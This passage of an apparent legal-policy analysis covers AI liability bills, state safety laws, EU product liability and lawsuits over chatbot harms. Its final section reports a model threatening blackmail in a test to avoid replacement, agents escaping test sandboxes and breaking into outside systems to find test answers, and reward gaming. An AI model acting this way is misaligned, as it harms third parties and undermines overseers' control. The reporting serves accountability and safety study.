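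Some of his examples fit the argument poorly, including a Dutch resident whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills eroded, and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content for OpenAI's ChatGPT. None of these harms came from Anthropic's models, so it is unsurprising that its prospectus omits them. The company's risk reports already address some dangers to outsiders in much more detail than the S-1 does. But those reports concentrate on catastrophes involving weapons or misalignment, so they leave out harms such as a clerk losing the habit of checking a machine's answers. That harm is relevant to a prospectus only if the resulting errors cost Anthropic money.

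## Bills and laws that tie AI liability to published documents

AI developers have so far published system cards without gaining immunity from lawsuits in return. Two American bills proposed granting immunity to developers that publish such documents, one for errors by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, and one for catastrophes. California, New York and Illinois have instead required the largest developers to publish their safety practices, without changing what claims injured people can bring.

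### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in June 2025. It would make an AI developer immune from civil liability for its product's errors when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client. A learned professional has specialised training and a licence, owes clients a duty of care, and exercises independent judgement when using tools. Lummis's office gave physicians, attorneys, engineers and financial advisers as examples in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a rash could still sue, because no professional is involved.

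The bill's broad definition of a developer covers companies that train a model, modify one, or only sell one under their own brand. An error can be a false, misleading or fabricated output, or a failure to do something the product is claimed to do. An incomplete answer also counts if a reasonable developer could foresee that the gap would cause harm. The immunity therefore covers some of the errors for which a negligence claim would be strongest.

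To qualify, a developer must publish a model card and a model specification before release and keep both current. The model card must describe the sources of the training data, the tests and their results, the product's intended uses and limitations, and the safeguards against errors. The model specification goes further than most system cards by including the system prompt (hidden instructions that the model receives before a user's question), any constitution or similar guide used in training, and the instructions for people who rated the model's answers. The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the fields it suits.

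Under the bill, a model card would have to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers". That standard could fall if the whole industry disclosed less, as the Foundation Model Transparency Index suggests it did in 2025. The rule on redactions is stricter. A developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. The bill does not provide for redactions to the model card.

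The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and plaintiffs could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. Other state-law claims over errors in professional use would fail, so the developer would no longer be liable for ordinary negligence in those cases.

A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after releasing a new version or discovering a new, material way the product fails. Suppose a developer learns on March 1 that its tool for doctors miscalculates doses for small children. If the error injures a child on March 20, the developer is immune unless it was reckless. If it still hasn't published an update by April 10 and the error injures another child, it loses its immunity only if the missing update caused the injury. The second family's case could be defeated if the child's doctor admits to never reading model cards. A similar admission by Karen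 Bartlett's doctor defeated her failure-to-warn claim over a painkiller.

The arrangement resembles the learned intermediary rule, which lets a drug maker warn the doctor instead of the patient. But that rule is a defense only to failure-to-warn claims. The RISE Act would block design-defect claims too, so a patient could not argue that the developer should have built a more accurate tool. No agency would check a model card the way the FDA checks a drug label. A drug maker also generally has to warn of dangers it should have discovered, while an AI developer's documentation for professionals need only cover "known" limitations. A developer that tested less would have fewer failures to report, though its model card would still have to match its peers'.

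Lummis argued that the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI" because professionals would remain responsible for their advice. But malpractice law makes professionals pay only for carelessness. Suppose a tool for reading scans misses ten patients' tumours, six of which a careful radiologist would have caught. Those six patients could sue their radiologists, but the other four would have no claim against a radiologist who took reasonable care, and the RISE Act would stop them from suing the developer. They would bear their losses themselves, like patients who suffer a drug's unavoidable side effects under comment k, even if the developer could have avoided the error.

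The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee. Congress had not enacted it by December 1, 2025, when it was supposed to take effect, and it will expire in January 2027 unless it is enacted before then.

### Illinois's bill on catastrophes

Illinois Senate Bill (SB) 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have applied the same idea to disasters. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) reports that Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill in February 2026 as an initiative of OpenAI. The bill covered "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing power.

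The bill protected developers from liability for "critical harms". It defined these as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused or materially enabled by a frontier model. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

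A developer would not be liable for such a disaster if it met three conditions:

- It had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It had published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model.
- It had published a transparency report at release, summarising its test results and its response to any risks.

These conditions required little. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of seven topics, including whether and how the developer used outside testers. A developer that used none could simply say so. The protocol also had to describe how the developer would watch for harm after release, but immunity required the developer to follow the protocol only until release. Developers could redact trade secrets and other proprietary information without giving a reason. They could skip both documents if they foresaw no material difference between the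 new model and one they had already evaluated in a similar way.

A developer that already had a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by letting a federal agency test its models. Complying with another state's "substantially similar" framework would also count. A company already obeying California's publication law, which gives no immunity, might therefore have gained immunity in Illinois without publishing anything new.

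The threshold perversely meant that a negligent developer could owe less for causing more deaths. If a court would award $5 million per death, the developer would owe $495 million for 99 deaths and nothing for 100.

Law professors objected to the level of fault that SB 3444 required. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior said that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities typically have to pay for harm whatever their state of mind. Courts have not put AI development in that category, but SB 3444 took away a claim that a victim would have had even under the ordinary negligence standard. Gabriel Weil, who has worked on bills in New York and Rhode Island to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

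### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for SB 3444, arguing against inconsistent state rules. A company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, said a transparency law should not be a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

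In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did not support the liability safe harbor in SB 3444. She said the company had backed the bill because it contributed to a common national approach, and that some people had taken its silence about the safe harbor as an endorsement. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published her testimony and treated it as a reversal.

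Some evidence supports her account. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), OpenAI's Chris Lehane had already urged California to accept federal and international frameworks as compliance with state law. SB 3444 would have done the same. However, the immunity was the bill's main legal effect. The bill had no penalty for a developer that published nothing, so without the immunity developers would have had little legal reason to follow it.

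Cunningham also retreated, writing in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief, according to PPC Land (2026), citing a Politico report. The bill never reached a floor vote. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

Anthropic had initially backed a rival bill, SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would have required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and chatbot providers to publish plans for managing risks to children. Munis reported that developers would be "held liable" if a model injured a child, but the bill's text created no claim for damages. Only the state's attorney general could have sought penalties, which were capped at $1 million for a large frontier developer and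 $50,000 for a chatbot provider. The bill would also have banned developers from using or releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk".

By mid-May, SB 3261 had not passed the Senate, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Transformer describes it as a continuation of SB 3261, but it leaves out the earlier bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

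### Publication without immunity

Illinois was the third state to adopt much the same rules, after California with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Legislators estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

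| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
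| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Immunity from damages claims | None | None | None |

In California and Illinois, the strictest duties apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, which they can do in a system card that contains the required information. So the system card has become a legally required document for the largest developers, but it does not protect them from lawsuits.

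These laws also don't give injured people a new claim. State attorneys general enforce them, and the RAISE Act creates no private right of action, as Fisher Phillips notes in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The Illinois law does not limit "any rights or remedies under existing law", so a victim can still sue for negligence or over a defective product. California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, which would have held companies liable for catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The liability provision was the bill's most controversial, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*.

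The penalties are small for companies of this size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. California's legislators originally proposed a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them some reason to promise less in them. California and Illinois try to counter this by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, but developers could still weaken their promises if they disclosed the change.

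Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a statement breaks this rule. METR could fault Anthropic's August risk report only because it had also seen the private version. In Illinois, auditors will see unredacted documents and will have to check compliance with the whole section of the law that contains the ban. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

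### Europe's product liability rules

The European Union has gone further by making it easier for injured people to recover damages. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The Directive classes all software as a product, including AI systems, while US courts are still deciding whether software is a product. It also treats the developer as the manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

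An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider labels and instructions when they decide what people could expect, but according to the Directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer therefore cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect. Comment l of the Third Restatement takes a similar position in the United States. A warning can still help the developer indirectly, because a court may reduce the damages owed to someone whose own carelessness contributed to the injury.

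The Directive also provides a way to get information from developers without granting them immunity in return. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. A developer that refuses faces a presumption that its product was defective.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as those of a client who loses a lawsuit because of an AI tool's bad legal research. Under the preamble, software is a product but information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not. Courts will have to decide how that distinction applies to a chatbot's dangerous advice.

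Illinois legislators have considered similar bills. The *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), introduced by Senator Mary Edly-Allen, set out design-defect and failure-to-warn claims against AI developers. Another bill would have defined AI as a product. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, told senators that this definition would be harmful because AI constantly evolves and responds to users' prompts. She also argued that liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the First Amendment. The Directive addresses the first objection by holding manufacturers responsible for defects that arise from updates under their control. It has no bearing on the second, which is a question of US constitutional law.

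Under SB 3444, a developer could have used its agreement to follow the EU's AI safety requirements to block claims in Illinois, even though the same agreement would give it no immunity from claims by injured people in the EU.

### Information in exchange for immunity

The case for a conditional immunity is strongest where no law requires disclosure. A start-up that sells an AI tool to radiologists is unlikely to have trained a frontier model, so California's law probably does not apply to it. The RISE Act would give that company a reason to publish its test results and system prompt. To qualify, even the largest developers would have to reveal more than the state laws require, including how they instructed their human raters. By contrast, SB 3444 offered a much broader immunity for documents that the same developers mostly had to publish anyway.

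Supporters also want legal certainty. Lummis's office argued that differing state liability rules discourage investment in AI for professionals. A single federal rule would reduce those differences, but courts would still have to decide which companies are a developer's peers, whether its model card matched theirs, and whether the developer had been reckless. The safe harbor for company forecasts was also meant to end weak lawsuits early, but judges have disagreed for three decades about what makes a warning "meaningful".

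The main drawback is the one in the saw example, where a cheap warning replaced a worthwhile guard. Suppose a developer with immunity skips $40 million of extra testing and repairs that would have prevented $100 million of expected harm. Society is then $60 million worse off, so exchanging immunity for documents is worthwhile only if the documents prevent at least $60 million of expected harm and the developer would not have published them without immunity.

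The exclusion for recklessness preserves some of the incentive. In this example, the developer would still do the work if it thought a court was more than 40% likely to call the omission reckless. Candid documents make that finding more likely because they show what the developer knew. This gives developers a reason to fix the problems they disclose, but also to describe them vaguely. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

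The threat of lawsuits is a weak incentive to prevent the largest disasters, even without an immunity, because no company can pay more than it has. But SB 3444's protection began at $1 billion of property damage, which the biggest developers could afford to pay, so the bill would have removed that incentive in many cases where it was still effective.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to estimate the size of the risks. The nuclear industry has a similar system under the Price-Anderson Act, in which companies fund a shared pool that pays once their own insurance runs out. PPC Land reports that insurance pools paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Weil cautioned against copying the government's part in that system. He argued that regulators know fairly well how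 to prevent a nuclear accident, and that if the government covered the worst AI losses without comparable safety rules, it would be giving up on reducing them.

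## Lawsuits over AI: warnings as a defence and admissions as evidence

AI companies have no special immunity, so they have to argue for the legal value of their warnings in each lawsuit. Their clearest success so far came in a case where the only person who read the false accusation did not believe it.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl established within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2025) call this the first defamation case against an AI developer over invented output.

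Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025, on three grounds that *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) describes as independent. The first was that a statement defames someone only if a reasonable reader would take it as fact. OpenAI had repeatedly warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. According to a commentary from the think tank AEI, ChatGPT had also told Riehl during the conversation that it could not open his link and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the accusation without checking it.

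The second ground was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent in releasing a product that it knew would invent facts. Cason replied that such a rule would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to prevent errors and warn users "industry-leading", and Walters offered no expert to rebut this. Finally, Walters had conceded that the accusation had not harmed him.

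OpenAI's disclaimers therefore helped its defence by making the accusation less believable and showing that the company had taken some care. But the facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and found the answer suspicious. The law professor Eric Goldman concluded on his blog, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that such a weak case offers only limited guidance. He added that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits over invented facts have no future.

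Walters had attacked that idea before the ruling by comparing OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who starts each rumour by saying it might not be true, according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). The comparison would be more persuasive in a case where the listener believed the rumour and acted on it.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death. The chatbot suggested that he could claim the discount after his trip, and he believed it. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* recounts that the chatbot also gave him a link to the airline's policy, which contradicted this advice.

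Air Canada refused to refund part of Moffatt's fare. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today, but argued that he could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website. It also argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled for Moffatt and held the airline liable for not taking reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy. The tribunal called the airline's second argument "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of its website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*).

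Air Canada's link led to the right answer, but nothing warned customers that the chatbot might be wrong. A customer who has just received a clear reply has little reason to check it against another page. A system card is a weak warning to users for the same reason, since the developer publishes it separately from the chatbot and most people who ask the chatbot a question will never open it. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, but they could easily adopt its reasoning.

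### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. He became withdrawn and dependent on the app. In February 2024, he died by suicide moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google.

The chatbot app in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) carried notices that its characters were fictional. But Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked, and that they stammered and appeared to pause while typing. Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let her product liability claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according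 to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech.

A notice that characters are fictional is not a defence to a claim that the company should have stopped the characters from saying they were real. Such statements may also weaken the notice, much as smokers said cigarette advertising had played down the warning on the pack.

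Google's role in the case shows how a company's research into a danger can become evidence against it. The founders of Character Technologies had worked at Google on LaMDA, an earlier chatbot model that Google refused to release in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had raised the concern that users might "ascribe too much meaning to the text", a phrase from a published research paper. Garcia claimed that Google later helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. To support that claim, she had to show that Google actually knew of the defect, not just that it should have known.

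Conway held that the internal reports and staff research, if Garcia's account of them was true, could support a plausible inference of actual knowledge. She used the researchers' phrase again to describe what the alleged defect had done to Sewell. Her ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the parties settled in January 2026 before a jury could weigh the evidence.

### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

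Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco that August, alleges that the chatbot helped him plan his death and never refused to take part in these conversations despite his clear distress. By June 2026, OpenAI faced dozens of individual lawsuits, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*.

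More lawsuits followed in October. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that it too could face failure-to-warn claims (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*).

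Florida's lawsuit, filed on June 1, 2026, relies most openly on what a developer and its chief executive have said. In the Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), the state brings ten claims, including design defect, negligence, fraud and failure to warn. Most of the claims are against both the company and Sam Altman personally. Florida alleges that OpenAI never told users that ChatGPT might volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence, or that it could cause addictive behaviour and cognitive decline in teenagers. The Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general accused the company of concealing serious risks.

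Yet Florida draws much of its evidence of what OpenAI knew from public statements.

| Statement | What Florida uses it to show | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 technical report, 2023: given unsafe input, the model may give "advice on committing crimes" | OpenAI has known of this danger since at least 2023 | The report also describes steps to reduce such answers |
| Altman, June 2015: AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" | Altman knew the technology was dangerous and was cavalier about it | He said it before OpenAI existed, about a different harm |
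| OpenAI's preparedness team, on the GPT-4o model: safety testing was "squeezed" | The company rushed the release | The team tests for catastrophic risks, not for conversations with distressed teenagers |
| OpenAI blog post, April 2025: GPT-4o's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous" | The model flattered users instead of challenging them | It concerned an update released after Adam Raine's death |

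The complaint cites the technical report but not the system card that OpenAI published with it. The report is the strongest item in the table because it describes a harm like some of those in the lawsuit and predates them.

Florida claims that OpenAI both disclosed the danger and hid it. These claims are compatible because the company was addressing different audiences. Researchers read technical reports, while consumers saw advertisements that showed ChatGPT helping people run a farm or manage their health. Florida says the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A disclosure can therefore prove that a company knew of a danger without counting as a warning to the people who faced it, which is a risk for developers who put their most candid statements in system cards.

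### How an admission becomes evidence

A plaintiff first has to get the statement admitted as evidence. Courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true. But Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) lets a party use its opponent's own statements, including what a company's employees say about their work while they hold the job. State rules are broadly similar, so a plaintiff can generally quote a developer's system card against it.

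OpenAI could not use the rule to offer its own card as proof that a model was safe, although it could offer the card to show that it had given a warning. The rule also does not cover what former employees tell reporters, and Florida relies on several former employees. Jan Leike, who had led an OpenAI safety team, wrote after leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Florida would probably need his testimony to use that statement as proof.

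Once the statement is in evidence, it can help prove negligence, which depends on whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the harm and taken precautions. Suppose a system card reports that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 100,000 conversations about medicines. In 20 million such conversations a year, it would give 200 dangerous answers. If one in 20 of these leads to an injury costing $500,000, the expected harm is $5 million a year. A $1 million filter that blocked half of the dangerous answers would prevent $2.5 million of harm, so leaving it out would be negligent under Hand's formula. Without the card, the injured person would need the company's internal records, and probably an expert, to establish the rate of dangerous answers.

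An admission matters more for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. In an ordinary negligence case, it is enough that the company should have known about the danger. For gross negligence, Florida alleges "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's lives and safety, which is much easier to prove against a company that described the danger in writing and went ahead. The state says Altman released GPT-4o after one week of safety evaluation when the model needed months, overruling staff who asked for more time. Florida has reserved the right to seek punitive damages.

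Whether an admission hurts its maker depends partly on how specific it is. In *Walters*, Cason held that knowing a model can make mistakes is not negligence, and she counted OpenAI's warnings in its favour. A general statement that chatbots err or a prediction of human extinction does little to help a plaintiff. Florida uses Altman's views on extinction to argue that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits, but they do not show that he foresaw a chatbot encouraging a teenager to harm himself. A judge might exclude his views because they could prejudice a jury more than they inform it.

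A statement made after an injury cannot by itself show what the company knew beforehand. Federal courts also generally bar plaintiffs from using a later safety improvement or new warning as proof of fault, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make such changes. For example, OpenAI added some parental controls in September 2025. Under that rule, a family could not cite them as proof that the earlier version was defective, but might still cite them to show that such controls were feasible if OpenAI denied it.

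### Published commitments as a standard of care

Walters lost on negligence partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher of AI output would have done. A developer's published safety commitments could provide such evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable in negligence cases. Its example is the risk management framework published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

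Their main precedent is a 1932 ruling, also by Judge Hand, about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. The court held the owner liable even though most tugboats had no receiver, because one cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. Under that reasoning, a developer could not defend itself merely by showing that its rivals tested just as little.

This argument rests on older cases, and *Walters* partly supports the opposite conclusion. Cason gave weight to testimony that OpenAI led its industry. Goldman objects that OpenAI largely sets the industry's standard and so will nearly always meet it, while smaller companies may struggle to keep up. The tugboat ruling could correct for this, but only if plaintiffs can show that a better precaution existed and was worth its cost.

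A company's own promises are more specific than an industry standard. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by highly qualified specialists and outside auditors, which Florida contrasts with the week spent evaluating GPT-4o. Courts commonly let a jury consider that a company broke its own rules, but they do not usually treat those rules as the legal standard. If they did, a company that promised ten tests and ran nine could be liable when a rival that promised none was not. A broken promise can still be persuasive evidence, because the company itself had judged the precaution worth taking.

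Kierans and colleagues expect thorough records to help responsible developers on balance. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good documentation of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability. That research reports professional opinions about another industry rather than court outcomes. Records help only if they show that the company acted on what it found.

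### Vaguer documents and fewer tests

If precise admissions help plaintiffs and general disclaimers help defendants, company lawyers have reason to prefer general disclaimers. A developer might replace "one dangerous answer in 100,000" with "the model may sometimes give inaccurate medical information". It might also decide not to measure the rate at all, so that there is no result to quote against it. *Garcia* gives some support to this worry, because part of the evidence that Google knew of the danger was its own staff's research into risks to users.

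One reply is that hiding a danger also creates liability. Plaintiffs can obtain internal reports during a lawsuit, and a jury is likely to judge a company more harshly if it knew about a danger and hid it. Florida's fraud claim rests on the contrast between what OpenAI allegedly knew and its public assurance that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". Suppose publishing a test result would add $10 million to a developer's expected damages, while hiding it would add $50 million if it were discovered. Hiding the result would save money only if the chance of discovery was below 20%.

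That reply works less well against a company that never runs the test, because there is no result to discover. Manufacturers generally still have to warn of dangers they should have known about, and Florida treats inadequate testing as negligence in itself. But the injured person then has to prove what a proper test would have found. Outsiders could sometimes supply that evidence by testing the model. Several commenters told the NTIA that researchers who evaluate AI systems in good faith should have a safe harbor from liability, which would make such tests less risky to run and give developers less to gain from not testing.

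### People who never saw the warning

A warning can protect users by prompting them to take care, and protect the company by making users responsible if they do not. It does not prompt people who never used the product to take care, or make them responsible for their injuries. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. According to Florida's complaint, he had asked ChatGPT how many victims would make him notorious, and minutes before the attack it gave him instructions for operating his gun. A warning on his screen could not have protected the people he shot, because he intended to harm them.

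The widow of one victim has sued OpenAI in federal court. The company has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known about the gunman's plan and had no legal duty to give any warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the second argument succeeds, it would defeat a failure-to-warn claim, but not necessarily a claim that ChatGPT should have refused to answer or ended the conversation.

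The gunman's own responsibility would still be an obstacle for the widow. A deliberate crime usually breaks the legal link between an earlier careless act and the injury, unless the crime was foreseeable. OpenAI's 2023 statement about advice on committing crimes could help her by showing that the company foresaw this type of misuse. OpenAI can reply that foreseeing misuse in general is different from knowing that one particular user was about to kill. Kierans and colleagues would hold developers responsible for such harm by analogy with nuclear operators, who, if they fail to provide adequate security, remain liable for what intruders do. Courts have not usually treated software companies that way.

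The main exception is harm that depends on what the user believes. Walters took no part in the conversation that produced the accusation, but OpenAI's warnings to Riehl still helped the company defeat his claim. An accusation damages a reputation only if someone takes it seriously, and Riehl, who had read the warnings, did not believe this one.

A warning can also reduce what a company owes a third party when a careless user helps cause the harm. Suppose a chatbot gives a man faulty instructions for rewiring his kitchen, he ignores a prominent notice to consult an electrician, and the resulting fire does $1 million of damage to his neighbour's flat. A jury might put 60% of the blame on him because he ignored the notice. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the neighbour would recover $400,000 from the developer and have to seek the other $600,000 from him.

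## What followed when AI developers admitted risks

Court rulings show whether admitting a risk helps or hurts a developer legally. Evidence of its effect on behaviour comes from what the developer, regulators and investors did next, and the useful cases go back only about 18 months. They are hard to interpret because developers often announce a problem and its remedy on the same day, in which case finding the problem explains the remedy at least as well as disclosing it does.

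### The blackmail test

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in May 2025, was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. In one test, the model read fictional emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement.

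Anthropic released the model anyway. It applied stricter safeguards at launch, but these were meant to prevent theft of the model and stop it from helping with weapons, not to prevent blackmail, according to the company's notice quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude 4 You*. Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation. It says newer models no longer behave this way, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. A 2026 post on Anthropic's research blog more cautiously describes "substantial progress" on the original tests. A model might also pass a famous test because it recognises the scenario.

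No regulator appears to have opened an inquiry over the blackmail result. California's SB 53, which the governor signed four months later, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but its definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Anthropic still raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, about three times its March valuation. Its revenue was growing so quickly, though, that the funding is weak evidence of how investors saw the result.

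A commentator for the technology publisher O'Reilly praised Anthropic's openness and thought most other developers would rather have stayed silent. Such praise could make a disclosed danger seem less urgent, but nothing suggests it influenced a regulator.

### The break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over five days the agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to its test.

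OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the logs of 141,006 of its test runs. Fortune (2026) reports that the company found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. Claude had gained access to three outside organisations' systems, and Anthropic published the findings on July 30. This is the clearest evidence in these cases that a disclosure increased the pressure to look for danger, although it fell on a competitor.

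Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists what the company did over the following month. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended some of the riskier exercises used to train models. It also built a filter that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check whether a model can escape before they begin an evaluation, and monitor it throughout.

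Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to two faults in its models. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model told it is in a simulation explains away evidence that it is not. The other was recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. The company acknowledged that it had described both as tendencies in earlier system cards, yet until July it relied largely on a single layer of defence to contain the models during these tests. The break-ins, rather than the earlier disclosures, led it to fix its test environments.

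Anthropic had acted on other problems before July, however. In February it discarded three days of training after a model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and flagged more than a tenth of the exercises for repair. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic took these expensive precautions because of its own findings, without a public incident, but it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside testers.

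These are Anthropic's own accounts. OpenAI took some similar steps. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies slowed or paused some training and releases, but neither was stopping altogether.

### Forms on government websites

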